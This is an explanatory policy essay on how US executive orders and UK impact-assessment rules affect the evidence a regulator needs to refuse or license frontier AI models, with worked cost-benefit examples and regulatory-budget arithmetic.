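# Cost-benefit duties and the evidence a regulator needs to refuse a frontier AI model

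## What a refusal is and what a duty to count costs requires

Many governments require regulators to estimate what a planned decision will cost the economy and to compare that cost with its expected benefits. US federal agencies have had some version of this duty since the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). The method took hold in fields such as car safety and air quality, where analysts can draw on long records of accidents and illness. A regulator deciding whether to keep an advanced AI model off the market has few such records, while the developer can put a price on every month of delay. A duty to count costs might therefore make it harder to justify keeping a dangerous model from the public. People disagree about whether that effect would be a defect of the duty or its purpose.

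### The decision and the danger

A refusal is a government decision that bars a developer from releasing a particular AI model or makes the developer withdraw it. It can be temporary or partial, such as a six-month delay or a ban on serving foreign customers. One example is the June 2026 US order that took two Anthropic models offline. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a range of outcomes after a risk assessment, from unrestricted release to no release, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for safety standards and possible licensing. They think release with added safeguards may often be the right answer.

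Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" matters because many of the safeguards they propose apply before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for regulatory use, and lawmakers have since looked for criteria that are easier to check. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law (AGORA, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A US executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary review scheme, uses advanced cybersecurity ability as its criterion instead. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic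 previewed in April 2026 that can detect very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them.

The threshold for catastrophic risk is much lower in some texts than in others. Under the California law, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The law excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions. The threshold affects the evidence a regulator can hope to find, because there are data on past costly cyberattacks but no AI model has caused tens of millions of deaths.

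Developers can answer such fears with a safety case. The standard definition, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the technique in 1965. An AI developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and support the claim with trials in which novices with the model did no better than novices with only a search engine. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists such "inability arguments" among the types specific to frontier AI. A safety case covers only the stated use, so a sound case for a supervised hospital tool would not support release to the general public.

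The regulator needs its own evidence to refuse a model. The evidentiary bar is the amount and kind of evidence a refusal needs to withstand internal review, political pressure and the courts.

### The ledger for a refused model

A cost-benefit analysis lists everything society gains and loses from a decision, puts a money value on each item where possible, describes the rest in words, and compares the gains with the losses. Each entry is the difference between what happens if the regulator acts and what happens if it does not. Suppose a regulator imposes a six-month block on a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The entries might look like this.

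| Costs of the refusal | Benefits of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Profit the developer does not earn | Ordinary cybercrime that criminals do not commit with the model |
| Value to customers beyond the price they would have paid | A lower chance that attackers disable a power grid or a hospital network |
| Flaws that defenders do not find and repair | A lower chance that a novice gets expert help with a biological weapon |
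| Medical and scientific results that arrive later | A lower chance that the model escapes its developer's control |
| Any national lead over foreign rivals | Time to improve safeguards before release |

When a regulator refuses a model, the benefits that users, firms and society lose as a result count as *costs of regulating*. Avoiding what most people call the risks of AI counts among the *benefits of regulating*. A regulatory analysis that reports large costs, along with benefits that nobody could quantify, may therefore be describing a useful model with frightening capabilities.

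A single capability can bring both benefits and costs. A model that finds flaws helps the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Anderljung and colleagues note that defenders could gain more in the end if they find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Whether the capability's benefits exceed its costs depends on who gets access first.

In an invented example, the analyst values the lost profit and the lost gains to customers at $3 billion, and the avoided cybercrime at $400 million, so the refusal has a net cost of $2.6 billion on those numbers. The row on biological weapons has no figure, because nobody has a defensible estimate of how much the refusal lowers that risk. Whether the refusal was a good decision depends mostly on how the reader judges the rows without figures.

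Some rows in the left column also have no numbers. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the June executive order on AI. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Fortune, 2026), and he did not want to endanger that lead. This forgone benefit had no estimate attached, but it was enough to hold up a text that officials had presented as voluntary cooperation. Fear of losses can therefore stop a regulator without any formal analysis, and the effect of a legal duty to count costs has to be judged with that in mind.

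### Rules, individual decisions and two kinds of duty

Lawyers distinguish rules from individual decisions. A rule is a general requirement for a class of firms or products, such as an obligation on every developer to test large models for biological-weapons knowledge before release. An individual decision settles the position of one firm or product, such as whether a particular developer may release a particular model. In the US, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act, makes this distinction. The National Archives' copy of the Act defines an "order" as the outcome of a matter other than rulemaking and expressly includes licensing, so denying a licence is an individual decision in US law.

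The distinction matters because a duty to count costs may apply to a rule but not to a refusal. The main US duty comes from *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton issued in 1993. It defines a rule as an agency statement of "general applicability and future effect". The distinction does not depend on economic size, and blocking one leading model could cost more than dozens of rules on smaller matters. A refusal may also simply apply an earlier rule, such as one that forbids the release of any model that fails a certain test. The arguments about cost may then take place when the agency writes the rule, years before anyone knows which model will fail.

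Duties also differ in strength. Some require a regulator only to analyse costs. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act, for example, requires agencies to describe how a rule will affect small businesses and what they have done to soften the impact, but an agency that has done this honestly may still go ahead with a costly rule. Stricter duties limit when a regulator may act. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 (Reagan Library text) told agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs.

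Order 12866 falls between the two. It requires a "reasoned determination" that the benefits of a regulation "justify" its costs, and it directs agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify. The Center for Progressive Reform, a critic of cost-benefit analysis, describes the change from "outweigh" to "justify" as an incremental step towards informality. The change could determine whether the refusal in the invented ledger above is allowed. Under "outweigh", an official who reads the order strictly would want the right-hand column to exceed $3 billion. Under "justify", the official could concede the $2.6 billion shortfall and explain why a lower chance of a biological attack is worth that amount.

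### How a cost duty could raise the evidentiary bar

A duty to count costs can hinder a refusal most directly through the work it requires. Order 12866 tells agencies to rely on the best information they can reasonably obtain about the need for a regulation and its consequences. For the most costly rules, they must also quantify costs and benefits as far as feasible and examine the main alternatives. A regulator under a similar duty for AI models would have to study lost sales, lost research and the strength of rival products before it could refuse, and the developer holds much of that information. Livermore (2022) observes in *Catastrophic Risk Review* that agencies have finite budgets for rulemaking and that analytic demands use them up. If a model is due for release in a month and the required analysis takes a year, the duty alone may prevent the regulator from refusing in time.

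In the United States, the analysis then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' significant rules. According to Livermore, OIRA and the agency revise the proposal together, and the alternatives they discuss are usually fairly minor changes. Pressure at this stage might therefore shorten or narrow a refusal rather than defeat it outright. The Congressional Research Service says that agencies do not typically decide on the analysis alone, and calls it one of several inputs, alongside statutory requirements and the administration's priorities.

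The developer gets another chance in court. When someone challenges a rule, typically under a provision against "arbitrary or capricious" decisions, the analysis is part of the record that judges examine. A developer who sues can quote the regulator's own estimate of the losses, which the regulator might never have written down without the duty, and ask what benefits justify those losses. But a careful analysis can also protect a decision by showing that the regulator considered the losses and explaining why it accepted them.

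Caution among officials is harder to observe. Staff who expect a hostile review or a lawsuit may drop a refusal before they propose it. Livermore notes that agencies sometimes don't pursue regulations they believe would fail a cost-benefit test, partly because the regulations would face review. He also mentions pressures unrelated to cost duties, including the need to stay on good terms with regulated firms and the hope of a later job in the industry. An abandoned refusal produces no analysis, no OIRA file and no court case, so a lack of court losses is weak evidence that a duty has done no harm.

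### The case against cost duties and the case for them

People who fear these duties point out that the costs of refusing a model are easier to document than the dangers of releasing it. The costs fall on identifiable companies, which keep accounts and have every reason to submit them. The worst dangers have never occurred, and if the refusal works they never will, so the regulator cannot point to a disaster it prevented. Phillips-Robins writes that policymakers commonly ignore a possible catastrophe when experts disagree about whether it could happen at all. As of 2022, no public regulatory analysis had tried to value the regulation of hostile or misaligned general AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. Phillips-Robins warns against demanding "implausibly definite justifications" for policies that will always involve great uncertainty, and quotes the economists John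 Kay and Mervyn King, who hold that putting probabilities on such events misleads everyone. If they are right, more research will not supply the missing estimates, and a process that gives more weight to quantified evidence will lean towards release however dangerous the model is.

Livermore also objects that US agencies analyse costs and benefits after they have decided to propose something. Order 12866 directs them to consider not regulating, but only as an alternative to an existing proposal. When an agency proposes nothing, nobody calculates the costs of its inaction, so on this account the duty can delay a refusal but never prompt one. Livermore thinks government inaction is much more likely than government action to make catastrophes worse, and he includes advanced AI among his examples.

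The opposing case begins with the people who lose from a refusal. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, expect AI to bring cheaper medical and legal services, personalised education and help with preventing pandemics. Someone who would have been diagnosed earlier with the help of a blocked model will probably never know it, and so will not complain. Officials who approve a model that causes a disaster can expect a public inquiry, while those who block a useful one hear mainly from the company. Officials therefore have reason to refuse too often, and a duty to count forgone benefits makes them consider the people who lose without knowing it. Refusals can also create danger, because blocking a model that finds software flaws leaves some of those flaws unfixed. Hahn and Sunstein, in *A New Executive Order for Improving Federal Regulation*, complain of regulations that have harmful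 side effects and sometimes high costs for low benefits. They say many agencies do not account adequately for either costs or benefits, and they want deeper analysis across more of government. Livermore considers the picture of the overzealous agency a caricature, because agencies sometimes do too much and sometimes too little. The case for counting costs can survive that criticism, since even a timid regulator may overlook losses that nobody reports.

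Defenders of cost-benefit analysis also doubt that its main rival, the precautionary principle, would do better. Under most versions of that principle, governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Phillips-Robins rejects it for extreme risks as unjustified in theory and indeterminate in practice, and borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people who decline to state probabilities still act as if they had them. A pedestrian who crosses the road, for example, has judged the traffic safe enough. By the same reasoning, a regulator who refuses a model has judged the danger large enough to outweigh the losses from refusing it, and writing that judgement down lets others check it. Phillips-Robins would still have agencies explain their reasons in words alongside the figures, because calculations based on tiny probabilities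 of enormous losses are unreliable on their own.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, go further and deny that counting costs favours inaction. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. That conclusion depends on officials accepting estimates of the danger, and the critics think they will not. An analyst would also reach it only if someone asked for the analysis, and Livermore complains that under the US system nobody asks until an agency has already decided to act.

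## US executive orders: which decisions they reach and what they count

The definitions in a few presidential orders determine whether anyone in the US government must count the cost of refusing a model. Order 12866 of 1993 still sets the basic duty. Since January 2025, President Trump has also capped the total cost of new rules, extended White House review to agencies that were previously exempt, and given officials quicker ways to repeal old rules. These changes make it harder to set up a licensing system for AI models, but they do much less to stop a regulator from refusing a particular model once the system exists.

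### The orders since 1993

Order 12866, titled *Regulatory Planning and Review*, covers rules that an agency intends to have the force of law. It requires a rule's benefits to justify its costs. It also directs agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits, unless a statute requires a different one. A rule is significant, and so goes to OIRA, if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, materially harm a sector, or raise novel legal or policy issues. The first licensing rule for AI models would almost certainly qualify because it would raise novel issues, even if it cost little.

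Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, adds a regulatory budget to that duty. An agency that proposes a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and the savings must cover the new regulation's costs (Federal Register, 2025). For fiscal year 2025, the combined cost of new rules and repeals had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal 2026, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that contains OIRA, gives each agency a yearly cost allowance. An agency may exceed it only if a law requires the rule or the director approves in writing.

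The director must also approve in advance any rule that is missing from the government's published agenda of planned rules, unless a law requires it. *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026), by American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks regulatory costs, reports that the agenda was not updated from September 2025 to July 2026. A regulator that wanted to issue a rule in response to a sudden jump in AI capabilities would therefore probably need the director's approval first.

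The argument for a regulatory budget is that the government should control the private spending it compels as carefully as its own. A cap also gives agencies a reason to repeal old rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Trump’s New “10-Out, 1-In” Executive Order* argues that new rules must already pass a cost-benefit test, so a cap can only block rules that would leave society better off. It counts AI firms among the new industries that keep finding fresh ways to harm the public. A new AI regulator would also have a practical problem, because it would have no old rules of its own to repeal.

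Congress might try to keep AI licensing out of White House control by giving it to an independent agency, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Until 2025, such agencies did not have to send their rules to OIRA. Order 14215 of February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) requires them to submit significant rules before publication, exempting only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In May 2025, OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The order also lets the OMB director restrict, within the law, what independent agencies spend on particular activities, so an AI commission could lose the money to keep working on a rule the White House opposed.

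Order 14219, also of February 2025, required agencies to list existing rules as candidates for repeal, including rules whose costs to private parties outweigh their public benefits and rules that significantly and unjustifiably impede technological innovation. An OMB memorandum of October 2025 then cut OIRA's maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for most deregulatory actions, and to 14 for the repeal of rules that an agency considers unlawful on their face, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). The memorandum also dropped requirements for regulatory analysis, according to *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026), a protest by three supporters of cost-benefit analysis. An agency that considered an AI licensing rule unlawful on its face might therefore repeal it after at most two weeks of White House review, even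 though issuing the rule could have required a full analysis and up to four months of review.

In the summer of 2026 the White House was still announcing individual repeals and claimed savings, but it said less about compliance with the ten-for-one ratio, according to *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group.

### Where a refusal falls

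Order 12866 covers only general rules, so it applies to the rule that creates a licensing system but not normally to the denial of a single licence.

Order 14192 has a wider definition, which covers agency statements of "general or particular applicability" and expressly includes administrative orders. Read literally, it could require ten repeals before an agency refused one model. The order's official guidance makes that reading unlikely. In *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (memorandum M-25-20), Clark (2025), who was acting head of OIRA, counts administrative orders only if they are "functionally equivalent" to significant rules or significant guidance and impose costs. His example is a federal public health order, which can impose binding costs on the public even if it is not a rule under the Administrative Procedure Act. He also excludes enforcement positions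 and letters about fact-specific complaints from significant guidance. An ordinary licence denial looks more like those letters than like a public health order.

| Decision | Analysis under Order 12866 | Budget under Order 14192 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that creates a licensing system for AI models | Yes | Yes, unless exempt |
| Denial of one licence under that rule | No | Normally no |
| Order that bars every model with a certain capability | Yes, if it amounts to a general rule | Probably yes |
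| General rule that restricts exports of civilian AI models | Yes | Yes, unless exempt |
| Export restriction addressed to one developer | No | Normally no |

The government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. Order 12866 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on the import or export of non-defence goods and services. A general restriction on exporting civilian models therefore needs an analysis, while an instruction to one company does not.

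Some refusals will be hard to classify. Suppose an agency refuses one model and announces that it will treat any model with the same hacking ability the same way. The announcement warns other developers, but it also makes the decision resemble a general rule, so OIRA could ask for an analysis and offsets. An agency that wants to avoid both has a reason to explain each refusal narrowly, which gives other developers less idea of how it will treat their models.

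Neither Order 14192 nor Order 14215 creates rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer cannot overturn a licensing rule just because the agency failed to find ten repeals. OMB enforces the orders. Within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, an agency that missed its targets must send the OMB director a plan for catching up.

### What enters the accounts

Order 14192 exempts regulations on national security, but under Clark's guidance a rule meant to keep AI models from helping with biological weapons would not qualify automatically. A benefit-cost analysis must show that the rule's primary direct benefit is better national or homeland security. If the rule has the force of law, the agency and OIRA must also agree that it meets the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act. That exception lets an agency skip public notice and comment when they would be impracticable,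 unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

Under the first condition, an agency must do an analysis to be exempt from the budget. This seems manageable, because the analysis must identify the main benefit but need not show that benefits exceed costs. The second condition is harder for a licensing system to meet, because an agency that spends a year designing the system and collecting comments can hardly argue that it had no time for comments. An emergency ban on a class of models would fit the exemption better, so the test favours rushed measures over carefully considered ones. An agency can also ask for relief because of an emergency or a deadline set by Congress, but in most such cases it only gets more time to find the offsets.

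Practice may be looser than the guidance. In the July 2026 agenda, the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on civilian technology, listed 93 actions as exempt from the budget, more than any other agency. American Action Forum said that the link between some of these actions and any listed exemption was "murky", and it suspected mislabelling. In *Week in Regulation*, it noted that two health department rules have since claimed exemption on another ground, that they would save the federal government a lot of money. Order 14192 also requires the OMB director to exempt any rule that the president's chief of staff asks to have exempted, so a licensing rule that the White House wanted would not need to pass Clark's test.

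Some statutes forbid an agency to consider cost when it sets a standard. Congress could write such a law for AI, requiring a regulator to refuse any model that fails a biological-weapons test, however valuable the model is. Clark accepts that Order 14192 cannot change such an obligation. But the agency would generally still have to offset the standard's cost by repealing rules issued under other statutes.

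When a government action allows something that was previously impossible or illegal, the guidance lets the agency count the full consumer and producer surplus, minus fixed costs, as savings. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay, and producer surplus is roughly what sellers receive beyond their cost of production. An agency that lifted a ban on a class of AI models could therefore count the benefits that users and developers had forgone under the ban, minus fixed costs.

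The agency would not have to subtract the new dangers from its savings. Clark tells agencies to count as savings only the kinds of effect they have traditionally counted as costs when regulating. For example, if an agency recorded lower medical bills as a *benefit* of a safety rule, higher bills after a repeal do not reduce the savings it can claim. Avoided cybercrime would presumably get the same treatment. In the invented ledger from the previous section, a block cost developers and customers $3 billion and prevented $400 million of cybercrime. If that block came from a general rule, repealing the rule would earn a credit of $3 billion before fixed costs, although society would gain only $2.6 billion even on the quantified entries.

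Agencies must identify the costs they could not express in money, explain why they could not, and ask the public for information. The weight of these costs then depends, case by case, on "their significance and degree of certainty". This part of the guidance covers only costs and cost savings. The counted cost of a licensing rule could therefore conceivably include the loss of a national lead in AI, even if no one had estimated that loss. Preventing a pandemic could not reduce the counted cost, however good the estimate of its value.

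Benefits still count under Order 12866. Clark writes that the budget "has no effect on the consideration of benefits" in regulatory decisions, and that agencies must still assess both costs and benefits. Formally, then, a licensing rule faces two tests, since its benefits must justify its costs and someone must find savings to offset those costs. Fraas and colleagues think that the budget has in effect replaced the first test with a comparison of only costs and cost savings.

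In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on gas turbine emissions that gave money figures for businesses' costs and savings but none for health. The agency cited uncertainties about how pollution spreads, how it affects health and how to value early deaths. It had published money estimates of health effects for about 30 years, and its scientific advisers had supported its way of handling the uncertainty. An estimate of the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe would be far shakier than an estimate of deaths from air pollution. If other agencies adopt the EPA's standard, the benefits of AI rules will appear only in words. Order 12866 allows agencies to describe benefits that way, and Circular A-4, the White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis, suggests ways to reason about benefits that nobody can quantify.

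### A licensing rule in the budget

Suppose that an agency requires developers to get a licence before releasing any large model, and that testing, paperwork and routine delay cost $200 million a year forever. The guidance tells agencies to convert future costs into a present value, the single sum today that is equivalent to the whole stream of payments, at a discount rate of 7 percent. In millions of dollars:

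PV = 200/1.07 + 200/1.07<sup>2</sup> + 200/1.07<sup>3</sup> + … = 200/0.07 ≈ 2,857

The agency therefore needs about $2.86 billion in savings from repeals. The guidance discounts everything back to 2024, so a later start would lower the figure somewhat. The high discount rate also lowers the figure. At 3 percent, the same costs would have a present value of $6.67 billion, though the savings from repeals would grow too.

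Suppose analysts expect the licensing system to prevent $1 billion of harm a year. The benefits are then five times the costs, and the rule easily satisfies Order 12866, but the agency still needs $2.86 billion in offsets. It would need the same amount if the rule prevented no harm, or if it prevented a pandemic that would have killed ten million people.

The sum could be larger, because a licensing system is only useful if the agency sometimes refuses a licence. Individual refusals do not normally go through the budget, but a thorough analyst would include the expected losses from them when the agency writes the rule. If the agency expects to block one model every five years, at a loss of $3 billion each time, that adds an average of $600 million a year and raises the present value of the whole rule to about $11.4 billion. An agency could keep the figure down by predicting few refusals,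 but a developer might quote that prediction later if refusals proved common.

Some agencies could offset the licensing rule's $2.86 billion cost much more easily than others. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, the official accounts for fiscal 2025, lists nine deregulatory actions and no savings for the Commerce Department, one action short of the ten it would need. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency that licenses reactors, had net savings of $488 million, about a sixth of the rule's cost. The Department of Homeland Security had $47.7 billion, more than 16 times the cost.

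Agencies can save surplus credits for later years and move them freely among their own offices, but they need the OMB director's agreement to transfer credits to another agency. A regulator's access to credits therefore depends on where it sits in government, regardless of how dangerous AI models are. A licensing office inside Homeland Security could use savings from unrelated repeals, while a new commission would have to ask another agency for credits. Commerce may be better placed by now, since it listed 64 deregulatory actions in the July 2026 agenda.

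### Evidence that the orders change decisions

According to OIRA, agencies took 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in fiscal 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1, and saved $211.8 billion. The ratio makes the policy look better than it is, because a new rule counts as regulatory only if it is significant and imposes costs, while any final action that reduces costs counts as deregulatory, even a small change in paperwork. Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the permanent collection of federal rules. The Treasury accounted for about 61 percent of the savings.

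The accounts do not show that the budget blocked any rules. Five new rules required 50 repeals, and agencies exceeded that number by almost 600. An administration elected on a promise to deregulate would have issued few new rules anyway. Figures for 2026 suggest that agencies can still issue costly rules. From October 2025 to early July 2026, American Action Forum counted 11 regulatory rules, with combined costs of about $45.7 billion, and 70 deregulatory ones. That is fewer than seven deregulatory rules for each regulatory one, short of the target of ten. The group counts published rules with measurable economic effects, whereas the official totals also seem to include less formal changes, such as letting airport passengers keep their shoes on.

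The savings are also disputed. OIRA projected $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2026, and about $1.09 trillion of the total by July came from one EPA repeal, which withdrew the agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and, with it, the recent limits on tailpipe emissions. *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (Farber, 2026) calls the EPA's claims of huge savings "a house of cards". If Farber is right, the budget is a weaker constraint than it looks, because inflated savings leave room for more new rules.

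A budget could still matter inside agencies, and the first Trump administration's two-for-one order of 2017 provides some evidence. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, studied five agencies in *Deregulatory Executive Orders Did Not Substantially Change Selected Agencies' Processes or Procedures* (2021). Three had not needed to postpone any planned rules. Officials thought eight of the nine deregulatory actions the auditors examined would probably have happened without the order. But the Coast Guard gave lower priority to 13 projects that would otherwise have gone ahead, including planned rules on offshore activities and commercial fishing vessels. Those projects would not appear in any count of rules OIRA rejected. This is a small piece of evidence, but it fits the earlier worry that officials drop proposals before outsiders can see them.

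OIRA review has rarely stopped a rule outright. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of the rules under review and that OIRA formally returned fewer than 1 percent. Returns depend heavily on who runs the office. In 2001 John Graham, then its new head, sent back 14 rules with public letters explaining what was wrong with them or their analysis, and in 2002 OIRA sent back four. In 2025 withdrawals appear to have jumped to 86 of 450 completed reviews, or 19 percent, judging by Ballotpedia's table. Much of the increase is probably due to the change of president, since new administrations usually withdraw their predecessors' unfinished rules, so the 86 withdrawals are not a count of rules that failed a cost-benefit test.

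Research gives little reason to think that cost-benefit analysis changes many regulatory decisions. Robert Hahn, who joined Cass Sunstein in arguing for deeper analysis, concluded with Paul Tetlock in 2008 that economic analysis had not had much impact on regulatory decisions. Caroline Cecot and Hahn later looked at 167 of the most costly rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits. They also describe agencies that wrote the analysis after settling on the rule. Stuart Shapiro, who studies regulatory review, wrote in 2019 that politics wins when it conflicts with analysis.

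### A 2024 forecast for frontier AI rules

A 2024 study used this literature and interviews with administrative lawyers to assess whether cost-benefit analysis could cause a rule on frontier AI to fail at the agency that writes it, at OIRA or in court. It concluded that this was unlikely. The author undertook the study out of concern that the method might exaggerate the costs of slowing AI down, but by the end had come to doubt that it was skewed.

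Most of the study's reasoning concerned OIRA. The Biden administration favoured regulation, so OIRA seldom forced withdrawals on analytic grounds, and strong political support for a rule usually overrode its objections. Most analyses were also too weak for OIRA to use in arguing that a rule should be weakened. The study's guess was that fewer than 15 percent of rules arrived with an analysis good enough to point to specific changes. Narrow technical rules would probably be more open to such changes than broad ones, because analysts can say more about them, but the study left open which kind an AI rule would be. Courts struck down about 30 percent of the rules they reviewed, but seldom because of the substance of the analysis.

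Several of these premises no longer hold. Most obviously, the current administration wants fewer rules, so OIRA now has political backing when it objects to one. The study also noted that independent agencies faced weaker requirements for analysis, but Order 14215 has since brought them under OIRA review. It said a second Trump administration might bring back cost caps. It said the earlier caps had probably achieved little, but warned that caps could in theory be a strong constraint. The new cap requires ten repeals for each new rule, up from two.

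The cap also weakens the argument from thin analysis. Before 2025 an agency could describe costs and benefits in a few pages of prose, which gave OIRA little to work with. Under the budget, agencies must use their best efforts to put the cost of each significant rule in money, and that figure determines how much they must save elsewhere. They can still describe benefits in prose, so a poor analysis, which used to protect a rule by leaving both costs and benefits vague, now mainly weakens the case for it.

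In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Dobkin and colleagues report that the government has since won about half of its disputes over what statutes mean, down from about 70 percent. A licensing rule based on an old, general statute may therefore be more likely to fail for lack of legal authority than for weak analysis. It could also be repealed quickly under Order 14219, which covers rules that lack clear statutory authority.

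The president's support still seems to matter more than the analysis. The White House can exempt a rule from the regulatory budget, approve costs above an agency's allowance or transfer credits between agencies, so an AI licensing rule the president supports could pass with a weak analysis. Without that support, the agency would have to repeal ten rules and find billions of dollars in savings, even if the new rule's expected benefits were many times its costs.

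## UK impact assessments and the growth duty

British ministers who wanted a power to refuse AI models would have to assess its costs and benefits before asking Parliament for it. As in the US, the regulator that later used the power would not have to repeat the assessment for each model. But Britain also has a growth duty, which requires listed regulators to consider economic growth in individual decisions, and a developer whose model was refused could rely on that duty in court.

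### Who could refuse a model today

No UK body appears to have a general power to block the release of a frontier model because it is dangerous. The AI Security Institute, the government's main testing body, examines models by agreement with developers and cannot order them to hold one back. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, included no dedicated AI Bill, an absence that the law firm Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) calls conspicuous.

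Some regulators can block particular uses of AI. The medicines regulator can keep an unsafe AI medical device off the market, and the data protection regulator can order a firm to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Ministers could perhaps restrict exports of a model built in Britain, but that would not keep an American model from British users. Refusing a model on grounds of catastrophic risk would almost certainly need a new Act of Parliament.

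### From proposal to Parliament

The UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023) sets out what a department must do before it introduces such an Act. The department first checks whether its proposal is a "regulatory provision", a term that covers legal requirements, restrictions, standards and guidance for business activities, and measures to enforce them. The term excludes taxes, procurement and grants.

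The department then estimates the equivalent annual net direct cost to business. It takes the present value of the costs that the measure directly imposes on businesses, subtracts any direct savings, and spreads the result evenly over the years of the appraisal:

annual cost = present value ÷ (1 + 1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)<sup>2</sup> + … + 1/(1+r)<sup>t−1</sup>)

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years. At 3.5 percent over a ten-year appraisal, the divisor is about 8.6. If a measure made AI developers spend £80 million on secure testing facilities in the first year and nothing afterwards, the annual cost would be about £9.3 million.

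That is just below the £10 million a year at which the full process begins, so ministers could impose the requirement through secondary legislation (regulations they make under an existing Act) with only a brief estimate of its effects. The exemption for low-cost measures does not apply to Bills, because an Act that costs little may allow ministers to make expensive regulations later. A Bill to license AI models would therefore need the full analysis even if the government expected it to cost almost nothing at first.

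The department then prepares an options assessment, which describes the problem, explains what would happen if the government did nothing, and compares regulation with alternatives such as industry standards. For AI models the obvious alternative is the present system of voluntary testing, so the department would have to show why that is not enough.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent advisory body, then checks the evidence. It gives separate green or red ratings for the case for intervening, the range of options and the choice among them, plus an overall rating. It scores the analysis of wider impacts and the plan for monitoring the law on a different scale, from "good" to "very weak". The RPC aims to finish within 30 working days. If it expects to give a red rating, it usually warns the department first and allows time for changes, which brings the total to about 12 weeks.

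Ministers can still go ahead with a red-rated proposal once they have seen the RPC's opinion, although the UK government strongly advises departments not to seek other ministers' agreement to one. The opinion becomes public when the measure reaches Parliament. The department also publishes a final impact assessment, signed by a minister, alongside the legislation. The RPC must check this final version only if the measure affects business by £100 million a year or more and either an earlier part of the analysis was weak or the measure skipped the first check.

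In an emergency, ministers can agree that there is no time for this process. They should then give Parliament the analysis with the legislation or as soon as practical afterwards. This exception suits a sudden jump in AI capabilities better than the US national security exemption does, because no one first has to show what the measure's main benefit is.

### Dangers without a price

Under the framework, departments need enough evidence that any risk of not regulating is "credible and real", but the guidance defines neither word. The more sensible test is evidence of a working route to the harm. Trials in which novices with a model did much better at dangerous laboratory tasks than novices without it would then count, even if nobody could say how likely an attack was. An official could instead take "real" to mean that the harm has already happened somewhere, but that would rule out regulating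 against an AI-assisted pandemic until one had occurred.

Departments should state effects in money where they can. If they cannot, they should give other figures, such as the number of households affected, and in some cases they may use words alone. If an Act leaves the details to later regulations, as an AI licensing Act probably would, the department should describe examples of how ministers expect to use the new powers. Where it cannot value the effects in money, it should provide at least a narrative account of them.

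Even at the options stage, the department must put a figure on costs to business, if only its best guess, though it may leave other effects unquantified. The final assessment should also give a figure for net present social value, which is all the benefits to society minus all the costs. If a licensing law costs £20 million a year and the department can describe the catastrophes it might prevent but not quantify them, the headline figure is a loss of about £172 million, discounted at 3.5 percent over ten years. Opponents of the law will quote that figure, even though the department can mark the overall effect as "uncertain" instead of "negative" and a minister can still sign the assessment.

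Failing to put a price on a benefit should not by itself lead to a red rating. The RPC can rate a proposal green while scoring its analysis of wider impacts as weak, if the evidence supports the decision to regulate. Its record on benefits without a price is mixed. In 2022 it rated the assessment of the Online Safety Bill fit for purpose, although instead of forecasting how much harm the law would prevent, the department had calculated how much it would need to prevent to cover its costs. That rating came under an earlier system, which concentrated on estimates of business costs and effects on small firms, so it is weak evidence of how the RPC would now judge the case for an AI law.

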